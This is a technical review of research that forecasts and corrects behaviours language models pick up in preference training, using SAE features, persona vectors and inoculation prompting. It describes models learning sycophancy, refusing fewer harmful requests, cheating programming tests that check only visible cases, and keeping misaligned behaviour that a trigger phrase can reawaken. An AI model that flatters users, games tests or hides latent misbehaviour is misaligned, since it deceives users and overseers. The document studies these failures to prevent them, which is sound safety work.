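Single features are often too narrow to represent a behaviour, so the researchers grouped features that tend to be active on the same texts, which gave 814 groups. For each pair $i$ and feature group $T_m$, they calculated

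$$u_{i,m} = \frac{1}{|T_m|}\sum_{g\in T_m}\Big(\mathbf{1}[c_{i,g}>0.01]-\mathbf{1}[r_{i,g}>0.01]\Big)$$

Here $c_{i,g}$ is the share of tokens in the chosen response on which feature $g$ is active, and $r_{i,g}$ is the same for the rejected response. Each bracket $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If a group has ten features related to refusal, and two of them pass the threshold in the chosen response and seven in the rejected one, the score is −0.5, which means the labels in that pair favour complying.

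The next step is to find out where in the dataset the labels favour a concept. The researchers sorted the pairs into 512 clusters by the concepts that appear in either response. If they had used the difference between the responses instead, the clusters would have had the preferences built in, and finding a preference inside a cluster would have meant little. They then compared the average score in each cluster $B_k$ with the average over the remaining pairs:

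$$\Delta_{k,m} = \mathbb{E}_{i\in B_k}[u_{i,m}] - \mathbb{E}_{i\notin B_k}[u_{i,m}]$$

The subtraction is needed because chosen responses may be longer throughout the dataset, and longer responses activate more features of every kind. If the refusal score averages −0.40 in a cluster about weapons and −0.05 elsewhere, $\Delta_{k,m}$ is −0.35. The researchers kept only differences that had the same sign in both halves of the data.

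A second version of the method first finds prompts, such as questions about physics, that activate a certain group of features, then measures how the chosen responses to them differ from the rejected ones. This can distinguish a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests from one that also rewards refusing harmless requests for advice.

Either version can forecast a behaviour only if the SAE has features for it. The SAE missed about 17% of the variation in activations on the preference data. The first version also excluded features that weren't in a group of at least four, so its forecast could leave out a rare behaviour that had only one feature.

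### How the forecasts compared with the trained model

Bhalla and colleagues had the models from before and after DPO answer prompts from the preference dataset, and measured how the activity of each feature group had changed. The first version's forecasts accounted for about 90% of the variation in these changes between groups ($R^2$ = 0.9), compared with about 58% for the version conditioned on prompts ($R^2$ = 0.58).

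The first figure is impressive, but the model had just trained on those same prompts. The figure doesn't show how well the method would predict behaviour in conversations unlike the training data, where a developer is most likely to miss a problem.

A forecast can also have a high $R^2$ despite a serious failure. Suppose the changes in 800 feature groups have a variance of 1 and the forecast errors have a variance of 0.1, so $R^2$ is 0.90. Then add one more group, for encouraging self-harm, that is predicted to stay the same but rises by three standard deviations. $R^2$ falls only to 0.89.

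The effects of training seem harder to predict in rare contexts, given the lower figure for prompts. Many prompt clusters contain about 0.1% of the data, or roughly 260 pairs. The average of so few pairs is noisy, and their effect on the shared weights may be small compared with that of the rest.

The method did give a useful warning about safety. It found many pairs in which the chosen response complied with an unsafe request, and after DPO the model refused fewer harmful requests on standard tests. So did the other models in the study, which had up to 70 billion weights. They also refused fewer harmless requests, so preference training seems to have made them less likely to refuse in general.

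The version conditioned on prompts pointed to four narrower habits: agreeing with users' speculative physics, writing fan fiction with objectionable content, recognising which benchmark a question came from, and adding links to answers on sensitive topics. All four became more common after DPO. Bhalla and colleagues chose these examples from among their most striking findings, so they don't show how often such predictions are correct.

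### Forecasting a model's values

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* reports similar forecasts for 265 values, such as playfulness or sensitivity to mental health. To measure these values, the team used 43,960 questions that each involve a choice between two of them. A judge model rated how much each answer favoured either value, and a Bradley-Terry model turned these ratings into a score for every value. In Olmo 3 7B, values related to safety rose during SFT and fell during DPO. They changed little in the final reinforcement learning stage, where all the rewards came from automatic checks.

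The forecasts adapt persona vectors, a method that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. As Lambert explains, a persona vector is the average activation on responses that show a trait minus the average on responses that don't, and researchers can obtain one from a written description of the trait. To forecast the effect of SFT data on a trait with vector $v$, they project the data onto it:

$$\text{projection} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v^{\top}\big(a(x_i,y_i)-a(x_i,y_i^{\text{own}})\big)$$

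Here $a$ is the average activation over a response, $y_i$ is the response in the dataset, and $y_i^{\text{own}}$ is what the model would have written itself. For DPO, the team instead used the difference between the chosen and rejected responses.

A positive projection doesn't by itself mean that the trait will increase, because $v$ may include something common to nearly all assistant data. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by comparing several datasets on one trait, but forecasting the effect of a new dataset this way requires first training the same model on known datasets. The values team instead compared many values on one dataset and forecast only which values would rise or fall more than others.

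The team tried three ways of representing the data: activations, gradients and text embeddings. Most of the forecasts correlated positively with the actual changes. Activations worked better for DPO and embeddings for SFT. Fine-tuning a model on buggy code lowered some safety-related values. Forecasts from embeddings missed this because the prompts looked like ordinary programming tasks, but forecasts from activations were moderately accurate. A 1% sample of a dataset gave nearly the same forecasts as the whole, which suggests the signal was spread widely across the dataset, as it was for sycophancy in Olmo 3.

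Much of this success may come from predicting how cautious the model would become. For many values in the test, the answer that best expresses the value is a refusal, so a model that refuses more often appears to hold all of them more strongly. The team wrote new questions that didn't call for refusals, but values related to safety still tended to rise and fall together. Someone who correctly guessed only that a model would become less cautious could therefore get much of the ranking right. The forecasts sometimes did better than such a guess, but the team calls its results somewhat inconclusive.

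Comparing only the chosen and rejected responses can give a wrong forecast. In one dataset meant to make models harmless, the chosen responses were safer than the rejected ones, so the forecast was that DPO would make Olmo safer, but it became less safe. The chosen responses were still much less safe than what Olmo would have written itself, which the forecast didn't take into account.

Training on 16,000 of Olmo 3's preference pairs changed the values more, and more predictably, when the labels were swapped to favour caution than when they were left unchanged. Swapping the labels reverses the projection but doesn't change its size, so the projection can't represent that some changes are easier to teach a particular model than others.

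### Correction as a test of cause

An accurate forecast may still be wrong about the cause, since a trait can become more common just because it occurs alongside what the labels favour. A better test is to change the training signal for one concept and see whether the expected behaviour fails to appear. Bhalla and colleagues compared four ways of doing this.

Data filtering removes the responses, or only the tokens, that express the concept. Reward shaping leaves the data alone and subtracts a multiple of a concept score $s$ from the reward:

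$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

The score can come from an SAE feature, a probe or a steering direction, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. In DPO, the labels reflect the original reward $r = r' + \lambda s$, while the policy should learn only $r'$. The loss for a pair then becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta_\theta + \lambda\,[s(x,y_c)-s(x,y_r)]\big)$$

where $\Delta_\theta$ is the difference between the two log-ratios in the ordinary DPO loss. At the start of training $\Delta_\theta$ is zero, and an uncorrected pair has a weight of 0.5 in the update. If the chosen response expresses the concept more strongly, so that the added term is 2, the weight falls to 0.12. If the rejected response expresses it more strongly and the term is −2, the weight rises to 0.88. Training therefore learns less from pairs that the concept could explain and more from pairs that go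 against it.

The third method, steering during training, adds the concept's direction to the activations while the model learns. The steering already makes the concept more likely, so the weights need to change less to produce it. The developer removes the steering after training. Inoculation prompting is a similar method that uses words: the training prompt asks for the unwanted behaviour, and the developer leaves that request out later.

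Filtering is a better test of cause than reward shaping. Filtering only removes data, so if a behaviour then fails to appear, and removing random data has no such effect, the filtered data probably taught it. Reward shaping can suppress a behaviour that the labels never favoured. Bhalla and colleagues used it with the opposite sign to make a model much more playful, though the model lost more accuracy as $\lambda$ increased. A successful correction by reward shaping may therefore be useful to a developer without confirming the forecast.

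### Planted traits and natural habits

The researchers first altered about 5% of the SFT and preference data to plant five traits in Llama-3.1-8B: formality, cheerfulness, overconfidence, avoidance of conflict, and a habit of working goblins into explanations. After training on the altered data, the model mentioned goblins in half of its answers to one set of test questions. Reward shaping, steering and inoculation prompting substantially reduced most of the traits. Removing individual tokens was less reliable for traits such as overconfidence that don't depend on particular words.

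These tests favoured the methods because the researchers knew each trait in advance and had clean examples from which to extract its direction. They then studied habits that arose from the unaltered data.

The researchers tried to reduce one formatting habit at a time: bold text, em dashes, emoji, horizontal rules or tables. Filtering tokens and reward shaping worked best and usually reduced accuracy only slightly, though the results varied with the tool that supplied the concept score. All the methods also changed other formatting. A linear probe for bold text, for example, behaved more like a probe for decorated answers in general. SAE features were more selective but reduced the targeted habit less, perhaps because the SAE had split bold text into several features and the correction covered only some of them.

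Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently made the model refuse more harmful requests without also making it refuse more harmless ones. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement. Steering the chosen responses towards refusal made the refusal direction less effective in the trained model, perhaps because the network learned to counteract it. Steering the rejected responses, which were often refusals, worked better.

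Corrections worked least well for the four habits tied to particular prompts. The best method reduced each habit on average, but the reduction was statistically significant only for invented links on sensitive topics. Filtering the objectionable fan fiction out of the preference pairs did not stop DPO from increasing it. Bhalla and colleagues then found a much larger cluster of such stories in the SFT data, so other preference pairs may have strengthened behaviour the model had already learned.

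General sycophancy was also hard to change. The SFT model already scored high, DPO changed the score only slightly, and stronger reward shaping brought it back to about the SFT level before accuracy began to fall. This agrees with the evidence that some sycophancy tests mostly measure what a model learned before preference training. These results don't refute the forecast about physics questions, because a general sycophancy test could easily miss a change confined to one subject.

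### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar et al., 2025) provides the main evidence that asking for a behaviour during training can prevent a model from learning it. Suppose a model flatters users in 2% of its answers, and 60% of the answers in the training data contain flattery. To match the data, training has to raise the log-odds of flattery by 4.3. If the training prompt asks for flattery and the model then flatters in half of its answers, the log-odds need to rise by only 0.41. If that smaller change carries over fully to ordinary prompts, the rate of flattery on those prompts rises from 2% to 3%, instead of to 60%.

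Wichers and colleagues tested this with SFT on four kinds of flawed data. In one, every solution to a programming problem was a cheat that passed only the visible test. Training on this data with two of the four inoculation prompts still left Qwen-2-7B better at writing correct solutions than before. Unrelated instructions worked much less well, so the benefit didn't come simply from using different prompts in training and testing.

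As the arithmetic suggests, prompts that drew out more of the behaviour before training usually prevented more of it afterwards. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases. The exception was the cheating Qwen model. None of the prompts made it cheat before training, yet they still worked, so the explanation is incomplete.

The method can also depend heavily on wording. In a mathematics task where the user was always right during training, telling the model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced sycophancy, but "respond as if" was much less effective. Prompts that asked for praise made the model praise users less but mostly didn't change how often it agreed with wrong answers. A developer therefore has to know fairly precisely which behaviour to ask for.

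Inoculation may also leave the behaviour in the model. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt that called it a malicious, evil assistant. The trained models still gave misaligned answers under some other system prompts, including harmless ones, that had no such effect on the original model. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) warns that restoring the training phrase, or a close paraphrase, can bring the behaviour back.

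Moving the inoculation to an earlier stage of training doesn't solve the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that, after training on risky advice, the earlier inoculation reduced misaligned answers from 49% to 21%, but ordinary inoculation prompting did better on the same kind of question.

### Why reinforcement learning is harder to forecast

Bhalla and colleagues expect their reasoning to apply to other kinds of training, but they tested their forecasts only with DPO, where every pair exists before training starts. For reinforcement learning, a developer could sample rollouts from the starting policy, score them with the reward model and compare the features of high-scoring and low-scoring ones. Under the covariance rule, this comparison should forecast how training first changes the policy, but the forecast can become wrong as the policy keeps changing.

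Suppose that for one prompt the policy writes plain answers 79% of the time, flattering ones 20% and careful ones 1%, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The average reward is 0.22, so flattery scores well above average and the developer would forecast that it will grow. With $\beta$ at one third, flattery does grow, to 45% of the best policy's answers. With $\beta$ at one sixth, most of the best policy's answers are careful and only 5% are flattering. A hundred rollouts from the starting policy would contain about one careful answer, and possibly none, so the forecast could easily miss the behaviour that training eventually reinforces most. The developer can repeat the forecast with new rollouts at each checkpoint, but each forecast is reliable only while the policy stays close to that checkpoint.
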